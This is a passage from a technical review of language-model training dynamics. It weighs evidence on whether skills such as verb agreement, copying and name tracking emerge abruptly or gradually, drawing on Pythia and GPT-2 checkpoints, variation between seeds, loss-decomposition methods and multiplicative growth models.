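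Singular verbs would follow the U-shaped curve in the fourth column. The average in the last column follows an ordinary S-shaped curve, and the changes before 250 million tokens are not visible in it. Bunzeck and Zarrieß saw similar mirrored curves within groups of related paradigms, where one paradigm improved as another got worse.

The example also doesn't reproduce the drop in accuracy on plural verbs seen in the GPT-2 models. For accuracy to drop, the default has to weaken before the agreement rule is strong enough to replace it. In the multiplicative model a skill can't weaken, because each skill has its own inputs and grows towards its own fixed ceiling. Here two skills compete to predict the same verb, so the assumption that skills are independent fails, and so does the prediction of steady growth that depends on it.

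Other evidence suggests that defaults do fade. Oba and Sugawara asked about both the person who provided the receipt and the person who received it. A model that always favours the same name does well on one question and badly on the other. In OLMo-2, the gap in performance between the two kinds of question was small early in training, then grew, and shrank again towards the end. Bayazit and colleagues looked for the internal features that matter most for agreement in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. At 1 billion training tokens, several of these features responded to specific pieces of words, such as "-ists". By 4 billion, a new feature responded to plural nouns that refer to people. They also found that the model learned agreement with irregular plurals before agreement across a distracting clause, so different agreement skills take off at different times.

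Another result from Evanson and colleagues seems to conflict with a slow start. Scores improved within the first 300 training steps on 95% of the tests that the models eventually passed, including those that took longest to learn. But early gains may come from a default answer that happens to be right. On the hardest agreement sentences, the models passed the test as a whole but never got above chance where a nearby noun matched the wrong verb form.

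### Real reversals and accidents

A dip in a single run may be due to chance. If a model's true accuracy is constant but its scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest and lowest of 47 checkpoints will typically be about 9 points apart. A real reversal should appear at about the same point in training runs with other seeds, at checkpoints the analyst chose without looking at those runs.

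The reversal in verb agreement is well supported, since it remains in the average over 48 seeds. The Chinese dips are probably real too, because chance dips at different times would mostly cancel out over 15 runs. But the published curves pool all sizes and seeds, so they don't show how many runs dipped, and the detailed analysis of "any" covers only one model size. The oscillating curves of Bunzeck and Zarrieß are harder to trust because they come from one run per model.

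Variation between seeds also casts doubt on a reversal across model sizes that Shirin Abkenar and colleagues call U-shaped learning. Given "Smiles indicate", Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters prefer "happiness" to "happy", the 6.9-billion-parameter model prefers "happy", and the 12-billion-parameter model prefers "happiness" again. The evidence for this reversal is one test item and one training run per size, and in the same study three of five GPT-2 seeds failed a verb test that the other two passed.

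Averaging over seeds can mislead as well. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models with 80 seeds to turn statements into questions. The training examples largely fit two rules, one based on sentence structure and one on word order. On test sentences where the rules disagree, a model that follows the structural rule scores 100% and one that follows the word-order rule scores 0%. With some mixtures of training data, most seeds ended up near one extreme or the other, so few models scored near the mean. On one mixture, six-layer models split this way, with most at 100% and some at 0%, while three-layer models clustered around 70%. When the training data largely fits two rules, the seed may determine which one a model learns, so a learning curve should show the individual runs alongside their mean.

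### Adding the missing sentences

To test whether frequency sets when a construction takes off, one would have to count how often it occurs in the training text, which is difficult. Renduchintala and Bhatia changed the frequency instead. For each of the nine paradigms below 50%, they separately replaced 1% of the training text with generated documents that contained about 3,000 sentences of the target construction.

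Eight of the nine improved. Accuracy on the "only" and "ever" pairs rose from 20.9% to 69.4%. On a paradigm about reflexives that come before the name they refer to, it rose from 37.2% to 78.9%. About 30 added sentences, repeated over 20 passes through the training text, were enough to reach 72.3%. When the same kind of model was instead trained on up to 10 billion tokens of ordinary web text, accuracy on this paradigm rose and then fell, ending at 36.2%. Ordinary text may strengthen a misleading rule faster than the correct one.

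Not every gain is reliable, because adding 1% of unrelated generated text changed one paradigm's score by 11 points, nearly as much as the smallest of the eight improvements. The ninth paradigm, which also concerns reflexives, stayed below 50% no matter how much text was added.

The experiment is good evidence that frequency affects whether a model learns a construction, but it compares final scores, so it doesn't show when the learning happens. Saving checkpoints during the same runs would show this. The team also replaced 0.01% and 0.1% of the text. If the added sentences were the only source of a skill, then under the multiplicative formula the skill would take off a hundred times later at 0.01% than at 1%.

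## Single tokens and hidden groups of examples

A BLiMP score averages a thousand sentence pairs, and each point on Frank's word curves averages about 50 contexts. If averaging flattens the curves, steep S-shapes should reappear as fewer examples are averaged. The smallest unit is one token in one context, and its surprisal at a given checkpoint has no sampling error because there is only one item to measure. But a single token can depend on several skills, so its curve may also be a mixture.

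### One token across seven model sizes

Michaud and colleagues, whose theory divides learning into discrete quanta, recorded the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of test text from the Pile. The models have 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. Each point on the resulting curves represents a finished model of a different size, not a checkpoint from one run.

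The average loss fell as a power of model size for the first six models, by about 17% for every tenfold increase, but the seventh did not fit the trend. The loss on single tokens changed much less regularly. It dropped at one size and changed little otherwise on some tokens, but fell at several sizes on most. Michaud and colleagues use terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if it depends on a single quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene, and polygenic if it depends on several.

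Minniti and colleagues built a polygenic task with known units, which shows what such a curve looks like over training time. The answer in each of their 32 tasks is 0 if two parities are both 1, and otherwise 1. One parity is private to the task and the other is shared by all 32. A network that has learned only how often each answer occurs has a loss of 0.81 bits. Learning the private parity lowers the loss to half a bit, because the answer is always 1 when that parity is 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when it is 1. In the task they highlight, the loss levelled off near half a bit and then collapsed when the network learned the shared parity.

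Nobody knows a language model's units in advance, so no falling curve could contradict the idea of polygenic tokens. A drop at one model size counts as one quantum, a drop at three sizes counts as three, and a smooth decline counts as many. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption that everything a model learns is discrete is probably their riskiest, and that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

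They also warn that the abrupt drops could be noise, because each model size was trained only once. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that on some tokens each model's loss is either high or low with equal odds, depending only on the random seed. Seven models can then produce 128 patterns, six of which show a single clean drop, with high loss up to some size and low loss at every larger size. If only 1% of the 10 million tokens were like this, about 4,700 of them would look monogenic. They suggest training several seeds per size to see whether the drop remains when the losses are averaged. The ten seeds that van der Wal and colleagues later provided would allow this for Pythia models up to 410 million parameters.

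Even a real drop in loss between two model sizes is weak evidence about the shape of learning over time. All Pythia models stop training at step 143,000. Suppose a skill takes off at step 100,000 in a larger model but would take off at step 200,000 in a smaller one. The skill then seems to appear suddenly with size, although both models may learn it along the same curve. Alternatively, the smaller model might lack room for the skill and never learn it. Final losses can't distinguish these cases. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits in a law where model size and the amount of distinct text both restrict how many quanta a model learns.

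The distribution of losses is also hard to interpret. In the parity networks, losses fall into two groups because tasks are either solved or unsolved, but Pythia's losses don't split this way. The most common loss is close to zero, and larger models get close to zero on more tokens, but most of the average loss comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. This is only weak evidence against discrete skills, because the next word of a text is often uncertain even for someone who knows everything relevant, so fully learned tokens would have a wide range of losses anyway.

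### A million tokens over training time

Chang and colleagues collected the curves over training time that the size comparison lacks. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters five times, each time with different initial parameters and a different order of the same 5.1 billion tokens of web text. They then followed the surprisal of a million tokens from unseen text through all 222 checkpoints of each run. They summarised each token's spline with measures that don't presuppose an S:

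- Final surprisal is the mean over the last quarter of training.
- Variability within a run is the standard deviation over that same quarter.
- Age of acquisition applies Chang and Bergen's halfway rule to the spline.
- Forgettability is the sum of all the rises along the spline, each measured from a low point to the next peak.
- Variability between runs is the average squared distance between the splines of different runs.

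They used regression to see which properties of a token and its context predict each measure. The most useful predictors were the token's frequency and its probability given the four tokens before it (its 5-gram probability).

| Measure | Correlation between runs | Variance explained by token frequency | Added by 5-gram probability | All six predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final surprisal | 0.98 | 26.8% | 32.5% | 61.2% |
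| Variability within a run | 0.65 | 24.8% | 5.0% | 31.5% |
| Age of acquisition | 0.84 | 76.3% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| Forgettability | 0.79 | 8.3% | 14.9% | 27.2% |
| Variability between runs | 0.80 (between sets of three runs) | 19.5% | 4.2% | 28.1% |

Frequent tokens reach lower surprisal, do so earlier, and fluctuate less. The other four predictors (context length, context frequency, context diversity and part of speech) add little to the prediction of any measure.

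In the third row, frequency explains three quarters of the variance in age of acquisition, even for single tokens. This supports a frequency account of take-off times less than it first appears to, because age of acquisition probably marks when a model learns a token's base rate, as it often does for whole words. If it marked when the model can predict the token from its context, the token's probability in that context should matter too, but it adds almost nothing.

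The halfway rule also gives dates to tokens that the models never learn. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that were in both the lowest 1% by 5-gram probability and the earliest 1% by date. For 96% of them, surprisal never improved on chance by more than 5%.

Chang and colleagues report many sudden changes but no slopes, so their results don't test the predicted curve, although their data could be used to do so. If a skill followed the multiplicative example and reached 10% of its strength at step 10,000, it would reach 90% at about step 19,300, with roughly 20 of the checkpoints in between. That is enough to compare a logistic curve with the alternatives for each token.

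### Rises that recur

The rises in surprisal are the most informative part of the data about the mechanism. Chang and colleagues picked out 269 tokens that were in both the top 5% for forgettability and the bottom 5% for final surprisal. For 92% of these, the spline rose by more than 2.5 bits at some point, which means the token became less than a fifth as probable, and later fell back. One token with large rises is "lane" after "fast", in a text that promotes the app tool fastlane.

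Much of this recurs from run to run. A typical token's curve in one run resembles its curve in another run more closely than 99.93% of other tokens' curves do. This similarity comes partly from features such as the final level, which hardly varies between runs. But forgettability also correlates at 0.79 between runs, and the published examples have peaks and dips at similar steps in all five runs.

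A rise that recurs across runs can't be due to an unlucky batch, because every run reads the text in a different order. It can't be due to the initial parameters either. Chang and colleagues conclude that some changes only become possible once the model has reached a particular state, and that some abilities therefore depend on others. The evidence on sudden improvements doesn't require this conclusion. In the multiplicative model, a skill with no prerequisites also starts to improve quickly only late in training, at a similar step in every run, because it needs that long to grow from a small start. The state that matters could therefore be the strength of the skill itself.

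Rises in surprisal, by contrast, need competing influences, like the defaults and rules in grammar. Chang and colleagues' results suggest a plausible candidate, n-gram statistics of increasing length. Their models' predictions most resemble those of a unigram model around step 1,000, then those of 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models, in that order. Suppose a token has a probability of 1 in 1,000 overall, 1 in 50,000 given the previous word, and 1 in 4 given the wider context. If a model went through these stages one at a time, the token's surprisal would be 15.6 bits (chance level) at the start, 10 bits when the model had learned base rates, 15.6 bits again when it had learned word pairs, and 2 bits at the end.

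"Lane" might be such a case, since it rarely follows "fast" except in a text that has already mentioned the tool. Tokens with low 5-gram probabilities also have the largest rises, which fits this account. On this account "forgetting" is a misleading word, as Chang and colleagues say, because the model's predictions may be improving overall while one correct token becomes less probable.

Gains on some examples can also cancel out setbacks on others in the average. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, find that the improvement in a language model's average loss slows abruptly early in training. They attribute this to what they call zero-sum learning, where progress on some examples comes at the expense of others. Larger models reach a lower loss before the slowdown and improve faster after it. If they are right about the cause, a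 theory in which skills only ever grow leaves out part of what slows training.

### Splitting the loss by direction

If one token depends on several skills, its loss curve has to be split to separate them. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) does this using the direction in which the parameters move. A model with 40 million parameters is a point in a space of 40 million dimensions, and training moves the point. The paper's method, POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation), divides each token's change in loss among a small number of directions in that space.

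1. At regular intervals in training, they find the direction along which the average loss curves most sharply. Each new direction has to be at right angles to all earlier ones. (Technically, these are leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.)
2. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, they measure how far the parameters moved along each direction. They multiply this distance by the slope of the token's loss in that direction, and add a small correction for curvature.
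3. They add up these contributions over training. The result is the token's projected loss, a separate curve for each direction.
4. They discard directions along which the average projected loss rises over training. In each remaining direction, they also discard the tokens whose own projected loss rises.
5. Within each direction, they group the remaining tokens by the similarity of their curves. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for dense clusters and leaves out tokens that don't belong to any. A token can belong to one group in one direction and to a different group in another.

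The second step is simple arithmetic. Suppose that between two checkpoints the parameters move 0.02 along direction 1 and 0.01 along direction 2.

| | Slope in direction 1 | Slope in direction 2 | Change due to direction 1 | Change due to direction 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | −5 | +3 | −0.10 | +0.03 | −0.07 |
| Token B | −1 | −5 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.07 |

The loss changes by the same amount on both tokens, so their ordinary curves look alike over this interval. The split shows that they improved for different reasons and that token A would have improved more without the movement along direction 2.

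### Carrying, appositives and "to"

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a small transformer that learns to add two three-digit numbers. They knew in advance that the task involves two kinds of skill, computing the digit at each position in the answer and carrying a 1 from the column to the right. When they grouped tokens by ordinary loss curves, the groups matched the digit positions reasonably well but not carrying. In the group with the largest share of carries, 51% of tokens involved a carry, little more than the roughly 47% expected in the tens and hundreds columns of random additions. When they used projected loss, that share rose to 97% in the best group, which contained about three quarters of the carries that the algorithm had assigned to any group.

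This comparison favors POLCA slightly, because the 97% is the best result over many directions, while the ordinary curves allow only one grouping. The team also chose the clustering settings and the type of direction based on how well they worked on addition. But luck can't explain the result, because groups had to contain at least 150 tokens, and the share of carries in a random group of that size has a standard error of about 4 points.

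They then trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on 115 million tokens of Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens of unseen text. They kept 26 of 30 directions, and 22 of these had at least one group that a short list of parts of speech could describe. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained appositives, noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Its curve was the mirror image of the curve for a group of similar phrases that were not appositives, such as items in a list, so for a while the same movement helped one group and hurt the other. Because these grammatical labels are fairly broad, the count of 22 directions would be more informative if compared with the count for random groups of the same size.

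In both models, some groups' projected losses plateau and then fall suddenly, as in an S-shaped curve, but Kangaslahti and colleagues fit no logistic or other function to them. They place a group's breakthrough at the step where the change in loss over the next 100 steps minus the change over the previous 100 is greatest. Every curve has such a step, even a noisy straight line. Applied literally to a falling loss, the formula finds the end of a fall, not its beginning. A group counts as having a hidden breakthrough if this step comes, on average, after step 1,000, when the model's overall loss has flattened. In the addition model, this was true of 36% of POLCA's groups and none of the groups based on ordinary loss. Because the measure is based on when the curve bends, a gentle bend after step 1,000 counts as much as a sharp one.

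The ordinary loss of the same tokens stays smooth when the projected loss falls suddenly, so the result is limited evidence about skills as test items measure them. If the model's actual predictions for a group improve gradually, the group's learning curve is gradual, whatever happens along one direction. The multiplicative model could still describe the component correctly but not the sum, much as a single word's curve can mix several contexts. But there are many ways to divide a smooth curve, and some will produce abrupt parts, so the split needs independent evidence.

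### Do the groups jump because someone grouped them?

A more basic worry about any method of this kind is that sorting examples by when their curves jump will produce groups with jumps, even if the curves are pure noise.

Suppose the losses of 5,000 tokens change at random over 50 intervals, and the changes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If we group the tokens by the interval in which each had its largest drop, each group gets about 100 tokens. A group's average curve falls by about 2.25 in the interval that defines the group and rises by about 0.05 in each of the others. On a graph, each curve looks like a plateau, a sharp drop and another plateau, with the drop at a different time for each group, even though the model learned nothing about any of the tokens.

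Kangaslahti and colleagues' procedure is less vulnerable to independent noise, because HDBSCAN forms a group only where many whole curves lie close together, which such noise seldom produces. Noise that tokens share is a bigger danger. If an unusual batch briefly pushes the parameters along one direction, all tokens that are sensitive to that direction move together and may end up in one group. The fourth step also guarantees that every group's curve goes down, because it removes rising curves before the grouping begins. For each direction, it removes nearly half the addition tokens and slightly more than half the English tokens.

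The carrying result partly answers the objection. The algorithm had no access to the labels, so a group in which 97% of the tokens involve a carry reflects something about addition and isn't only a product of sorting. But the result doesn't show that the model learns to carry abruptly. When the team used the labels to separate tokens with and without a carry and plotted the ordinary loss of each set, carrying did not stand out clearly.

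They also repeated the analysis with random directions. The best group was still 90% carries, but only 3% of groups had a late breakthrough, compared with 36% before. So the procedure doesn't create late breakthroughs in just any directions. The 90% result suggests that much of the information about carrying lies in the tokens' gradients rather than in any special choice of direction. The difference in late breakthroughs has two possible explanations. The real events may take place along directions of high curvature, or choosing directions for their curvature at particular checkpoints may favour those along which the loss changes quickly at some point.

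A second training run would be a better control. The analyst would form the groups in one run and then plot the same tokens in a run with a different seed. If the jump reflects a skill, it should reappear at about the same step. If it came from the sorting or from a disturbance in the first run, the group's average curve in the second run should be no steeper than that of random tokens with similar frequency and final surprisal. The analyst could then compare how well a logistic and smoother alternatives fit the second run's curves, which were not used to form the groups. For ordinary loss, Chang and colleagues' five runs already provide the data for this test. The test is harder for projected loss because two runs may store the same skill along different directions, which the analyst would have to match.

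Another option is to form the groups without using any curves, as Michaud and colleagues did with the smallest of their Pythia models. They took 10,000 tokens that the finished model predicted correctly and with confidence, and calculated for each one how the loss would respond to a small change in every parameter. They then sorted the tokens into 400 groups with similar responses, which presumably rely on the same parts of the network. Many of the groups made sense. One consisted of numbers that continue a sequence, and most of the others contained a single token that was predictable for the same reason each time, such as a line break at a regular place. Liu and colleagues, in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, object that quanta found this way often don't correspond to skills people can interpret.

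The sizes of the groups roughly followed a power law, with an exponent of −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this is weak support for the theory at best. The groups themselves matter more than their sizes for testing whether learning curves are S-shaped. They were made using one finished model, so the method doesn't guarantee that the tokens in a group improved at the same time. If a group's average loss fell steeply over Pythia's checkpoints, the steepness could not be a result of sorting tokens by when their loss jumped.

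Minniti and colleagues recently tried to recover quanta with a method that falls somewhere between the two approaches. They trained a small transformer on 300 numbers to write out numerals in English words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". For each predicted word and each interval between checkpoints, they estimated how much the training updates helped that prediction. They then looked for sets of predictions that benefited at the same times. A prediction was either in a set or not, but a set's progress over time could follow any curve that never decreased. Of the 13 sets, three made nearly all their progress before the first saved checkpoint, and the others did so at different times between about steps 250 and 1,500. The average over the sets still looked like a staircase, although the fitting method did not require steps. Since the sets are defined by shared timing, the objection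 about sorting applies here too, and Minniti and colleagues list stability across runs among the things still to be checked.

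## Copying and name tracking in Pythia runs with different seeds

Researchers can define string copying as a skill before they look at any learning curve, so they don't have to sort tokens by when their loss fell. Copying also depends on a part of the transformer that is fairly easy to inspect, the attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens feed into each prediction. A head gives every earlier token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then passes on a mixture of information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The table of weights is called the head's attention pattern. To copy a "9" from earlier in the text, some head has to put much of its weight on that "9".

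### One prompt, ten runs

Baherwani and colleagues tested all ten seeds of the five Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. They used four tasks, with a single prompt for each:

- **Copying.** The prompt contains a string of numbers, then the same string without its last token.
- **In-context repetition.** A word such as "attention" has already appeared, and the model has to complete "atten" with "tion".
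- **Pattern completion.** The model has to continue a numbered list.
- **Indirect object identification.** After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". This is the name tracking of the section's title.

A run has the skill if, at the last checkpoint, it gives the right token a higher probability than any other token in the vocabulary. For the runs that pass, a binary search finds the take-off time. It tests a checkpoint halfway through the list and continues in the earlier half if the answer is right, or in the later half if it is wrong. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. The take-off time is the midpoint between the first checkpoint with the right answer and the one before it.

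The search works only if a run that solves a prompt keeps solving it at later checkpoints, which Baherwani and colleagues say they confirmed. If a run's answer went from right to wrong and back to right, the search could pick either the first or the second time it became right. A run that lost the skill just before the end would count as never having had it.

All ten runs solved the copying prompt at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Larger models also solved it earlier on average, though runs of the same size began improving rapidly at widely different times. Averaging only the successful runs would understate the effect of size, because it would leave out runs that had not solved the prompt by the end of training, which were most common among the small models. Even small models learned in-context repetition early, while most runs at around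 124 million parameters still lacked name tracking.

*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a companion article to the paper, describes a 410-million-parameter run in which the probability of the right token in copying stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 in a very short interval. Probability is a graded measure, so strict scoring can't have produced this jump.

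Baherwani and colleagues did not average over prompts because they found that different prompts for the same task take off at different times. "The take-off time of copying" therefore means the take-off time of one particular string. They attribute the scatter between runs to the initial parameters, but checking this would require the 160-million-parameter runs that vary only one source of randomness.

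The scatter is easy to miss in broader measures. Van der Wal and colleagues divided each run into phases based on statistics of its parameters, and runs of the same size mostly changed phase at similar steps. The exceptions were the two unstable 410-million-parameter runs, which still solved the copying prompt.

### Later attention in an earlier model

To find what changes at the jump, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that solves the prompt with the one before it. They ran the later model on the prompt and recorded every head's attention pattern. Then they ran the earlier model on the same prompt with one head's pattern replaced by the later version, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. They did this for each head except those whose only change was to shift attention to the first token of the text, as many heads do when they have nothing to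 add to the output.

Replacing the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. For copying, the companion article reports that two heads were nearly enough. One attends to the previous token and the other to the token the model should copy. Before the jump, both spread their attention almost evenly.

So the earlier model could already use the right information once attention delivered it. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that learning the attention pattern is the bottleneck. The result looks somewhat stronger than it is, because they chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they then used to measure the recovery. When they compared different copying prompts at 410 million parameters, the sets of top heads overlapped 4.7 times as much as random sets would, on average over seven runs, but only 1.4 times as much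 in one of those runs.

A copied pattern also contains the location of the answer. It shows that the earlier model attended to the wrong place, but not whether the cause was the head's own parameters or earlier layers that did not yet supply the information the head needs to find the right place.

### A head moved to an earlier checkpoint

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) addresses this second problem with an experiment on name tracking. It tests whether Pythia models give a higher probability to Mary or to John in sentences like the one above. Accuracy started near 50%, the level expected by chance. In the official 160-million-parameter model, it fell to 32% at step 2,000 and later climbed to nearly 100%. Nine other runs of the same size also fell below chance, to 27.7% on average. Meanwhile, the official model's loss on ordinary text kept falling.

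The dip has the same form as the reversals in grammar, with one skill opposing another. By step 2,000, some heads copy the name that appeared twice, but a head that later lowers that name's probability still has little effect.

Dahiya and Blondin copied this suppressing head's parameters from the end of training into the checkpoint where accuracy was lowest, changing nothing else. This moved the preference for the right name 35% of the way to its final level in the 160-million-parameter model, 68% in the 410-million model and 41% in the 1-billion model. The copied head could only work if the early model already supplied usable inputs, so much of what was missing was in the head itself. The copied parameters determine both where the head attends and what it passes on, so this experiment doesn't isolate the attention pattern. It complements the other experiment, which isolates the pattern but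 doesn't show where the fault lies.

A binary search based on which of the two names the model prefers would be unreliable, because the model could get a prompt right, then wrong, then right again. Baherwani and colleagues' stricter test mostly avoids this problem. At the low point in the 160-million-parameter model, John has an average probability of only 2.4% and Mary 1.2%, so neither name is usually the top prediction. This is also why name tracking can be missing from most small runs on the stricter test but nearly perfect in a small model when only the two names are compared.

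### Sixteen parities at once

Real text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built tasks that have one. In the linear map task, the model reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 more, each the parity of three of the first 16. The three bits used for each output stay the same throughout a run. This amounts to 16 sparse parity problems, all equally common and equally complex.

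A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned the outputs one at a time. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply whenever it learned another output. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads narrowed their attention to the relevant bits. Runs with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times.

In the multiplicative model, skills with the same frequency and starting strength take off together, so here only different starting strengths could explain different takeoff times. With two factors, those strengths have to differ greatly. A skill has to start at a millionth of its final strength to take twice as long as one that starts at a thousandth. With three equal factors, it only has to start at about 1/7,000 of its final strength.

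The team then varied the task and the network:

- **Sparsity.** With 16 input bits, the hardest parities were those that depend on about half of the bits. With 32, almost nothing was learnable in 10,000 steps except parities of a single bit or of all 32.
- **Context length.** In a second task, based on cellular automata, each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Longer rows multiplied the length of the initial plateau, and with 512 cells per row no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. The number of possible rules hardly affected the plateau.
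- **Number of heads.** More heads gave a lower final loss on both tasks. When the total width was fixed, 128 tiny heads still solved the linear map, but they did worse on the cellular automata, where each head needs room to store information about the rule.

The team also artificially raised the scores of the correct positions during training, and the plateaus almost disappeared. With 512 cells per row, the model began to improve after about 100 steps, as it did with much shorter rows. This is the best evidence for the bottleneck because the intervention changes how the model learns, not only what a finished checkpoint can do. However, the evidence applies to tasks that consist almost entirely of finding the right positions, and most of language modelling is not like that.

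### Heads that form on schedule

Earlier research on attention found much less randomness. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, which complete repeated sequences. If "A B" has occurred before and the current token is A, the head attends to the earlier B and makes B more probable. These heads appeared abruptly and early in training in models of all sizes with at least two layers.

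Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the step at which the heads begin to form follows a simple formula,

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is their length in tokens. Model size did not improve the prediction significantly, and runs with three different seeds agreed closely. For Pythia's batches, the formula gives a start at about step 390. This fits the finding of Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, that most Pythia models have induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000.

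Aoyama and colleagues also changed how often pairs of tokens repeat in the training text, which is close to changing the frequency of the skill. With fewer repeats, the heads formed more slowly and ended up weaker, but the point at which they started forming did not change significantly. The multiplicative model predicts that a rarer skill starts later and rises more slowly. Only the slower rise is clear in these results, although with so few runs, a moderate change in the starting point could have gone unnoticed.

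Heads that attend to the previous token, which induction heads rely on, also appear at similar times across seeds. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked them in nine seeds of four Pythia sizes. They appeared between about steps 512 and 2,000 in every run, slightly earlier and more steeply in larger models. Between pairs of seeds of the same model size, the curves had an average correlation of 0.99.

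Both kinds of head that copying needs are therefore present early in every run, but performance on the copying prompt jumps at different times in different runs. This may be partly because induction heads are usually tested on random repeated tokens, where few other predictions compete with copying, whereas in a string of numbers the copied token must compete with other plausible numbers. The test prompts may also need different heads. In the example Baherwani and colleagues show, the two copying heads still spread their attention almost evenly across the prompt just before the jump, so induction heads elsewhere in the network had not been enough for copying.

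### Late or never

Some of the small runs that failed to copy might have succeeded with more training, while others might have reached a solution that would never lead to copying. A test at the last checkpoint can't distinguish these cases.

There is some evidence that a run can fail permanently. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size. All the models were trained until they had mastered the shorter sums, but on the 40-digit sums they split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. As models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained only one model per size could easily mistake the gradual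 change in the odds of success for a sudden new ability.

The same study made 80 copies of a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and output layer of each with different random numbers, and trained them on multiple-choice questions mixed with news text. With 5% questions, most of the 80 models failed to answer in the right format. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% they all learned the format. More examples therefore raised the probability of learning within a fixed amount of training. The extra examples could speed up learning that is under way in every run, or they could help more runs avoid getting permanently stuck.

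### How narrow a rise can be

The width of a rise, measured from 10% to 90% of full strength, tests the multiplicative model more directly. With two factors, the width divided by the half-time is 4.39/ln(S/R₀ − 1), so a narrow rise late in training requires a very small starting strength R₀.

In the linear map, one output's loss dropped between steps 2,500 and 3,000. If the rise from 10% to 90% happened within that interval, its width was at most 500 steps and its half-time was about 2,750 steps, so the ratio of width to half-time was at most about 0.18. A product of two factors could rise this sharply only if it started at about one 30-billionth of its final value.

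Three equal factors change the result completely. Solving dR/dt = 3ηp R^(4/3)(S − R) gives, for a small start,

width / half-time ≈ 6.0 / (3(S/R₀)^(1/3) − 2.6)

With three factors, a ratio of 0.18 requires a start of only one in 1,700, because the slow phase lasts longer. A weak skill grows exponentially when there are two factors, so even a tiny start delays it only moderately. With three, its growth is slower than exponential at first and then accelerates, which makes the wait long compared with the rise.

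In Pythia, the same ratio of 0.18 applies to a rise between steps 5,000 and 6,000. Copying may well emerge that late. Baherwani and colleagues trained new 160-million-parameter models on a different text collection with four seeds, and none could copy the string at step 5,000, when the runs ended.

However, the probability of the right token can jump while the skill's strength grows gradually. Suppose that the strength adds to the token's log-odds, which start at −10.8 (chance among 50,000 tokens) and end at +10.8. The probability rises from 10% to 90% as the log-odds go from −2.2 to +2.2, while the strength grows only from 40% to 60% of its final value. The table shows the starting strength that each version needs, as a fraction of the final strength.

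| | Rise between steps 5,000 and 6,000 | Rise between steps 50,000 and 51,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Width / half-time, at most | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Two factors, strength measured directly | 1 in 30 billion | 1 in 10^96 |
| Three equal factors, strength measured directly | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 1 million |
| Two factors, measured as a probability | 1 in 95 | 1 in 10^18 |
| Three equal factors, measured as a probability | 1 in 23 | 1 in 6,300 |

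The second column is hypothetical, but it shows how quickly the two-factor version becomes impossible. The usual 32-bit numbers can't represent a value as small as one part in 10^96. The correction for probability also favors the two-factor version. If the probability levels off at 0.6, about the level that the 410-million-parameter run reached in its jump, the two-factor version has to start at about one in 600,000, rather than one in 95, to match the earlier rise.

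Sharp jumps, especially late in training, are therefore evidence against a two-factor model, but not against products in general. More than two factors would be natural for copying, because a head's score for a token is a product of two sets of parameters, what the head adds to the prediction is a product of two more, and copying needs two heads in sequence. However, the formula assumes that all factors start out equal, which is unlikely for real factors, and a factor that starts out large contributes little to the delay.

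### What one head did between steps 2,000 and 3,000

Dahiya and Blondin measured how much attention the suppressing head in the 160-million-parameter model put on the second mention of the repeated name. The share was 0.9% at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000, and 93% at the end of training. A two-factor curve through these values would have to start at about one 100-millionth of the final level. The required start is this low partly because of warm-up, which lasts 1,430 steps in the Pythia recipe that Baherwani and colleagues followed. If training is measured in cumulative learning rate instead of steps, the required start is about one 800,000th of the final level.

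The actual starting attention was almost certainly much higher. The example prompt has 14 tokens, so an untrained head that spreads its attention evenly gives each of them about 7%. Attention to the name probably fell before it rose, which a single growing strength can't produce. The attention scores behind the weights could still follow the multiplicative model, because a token's weight also falls when another token's score rises.

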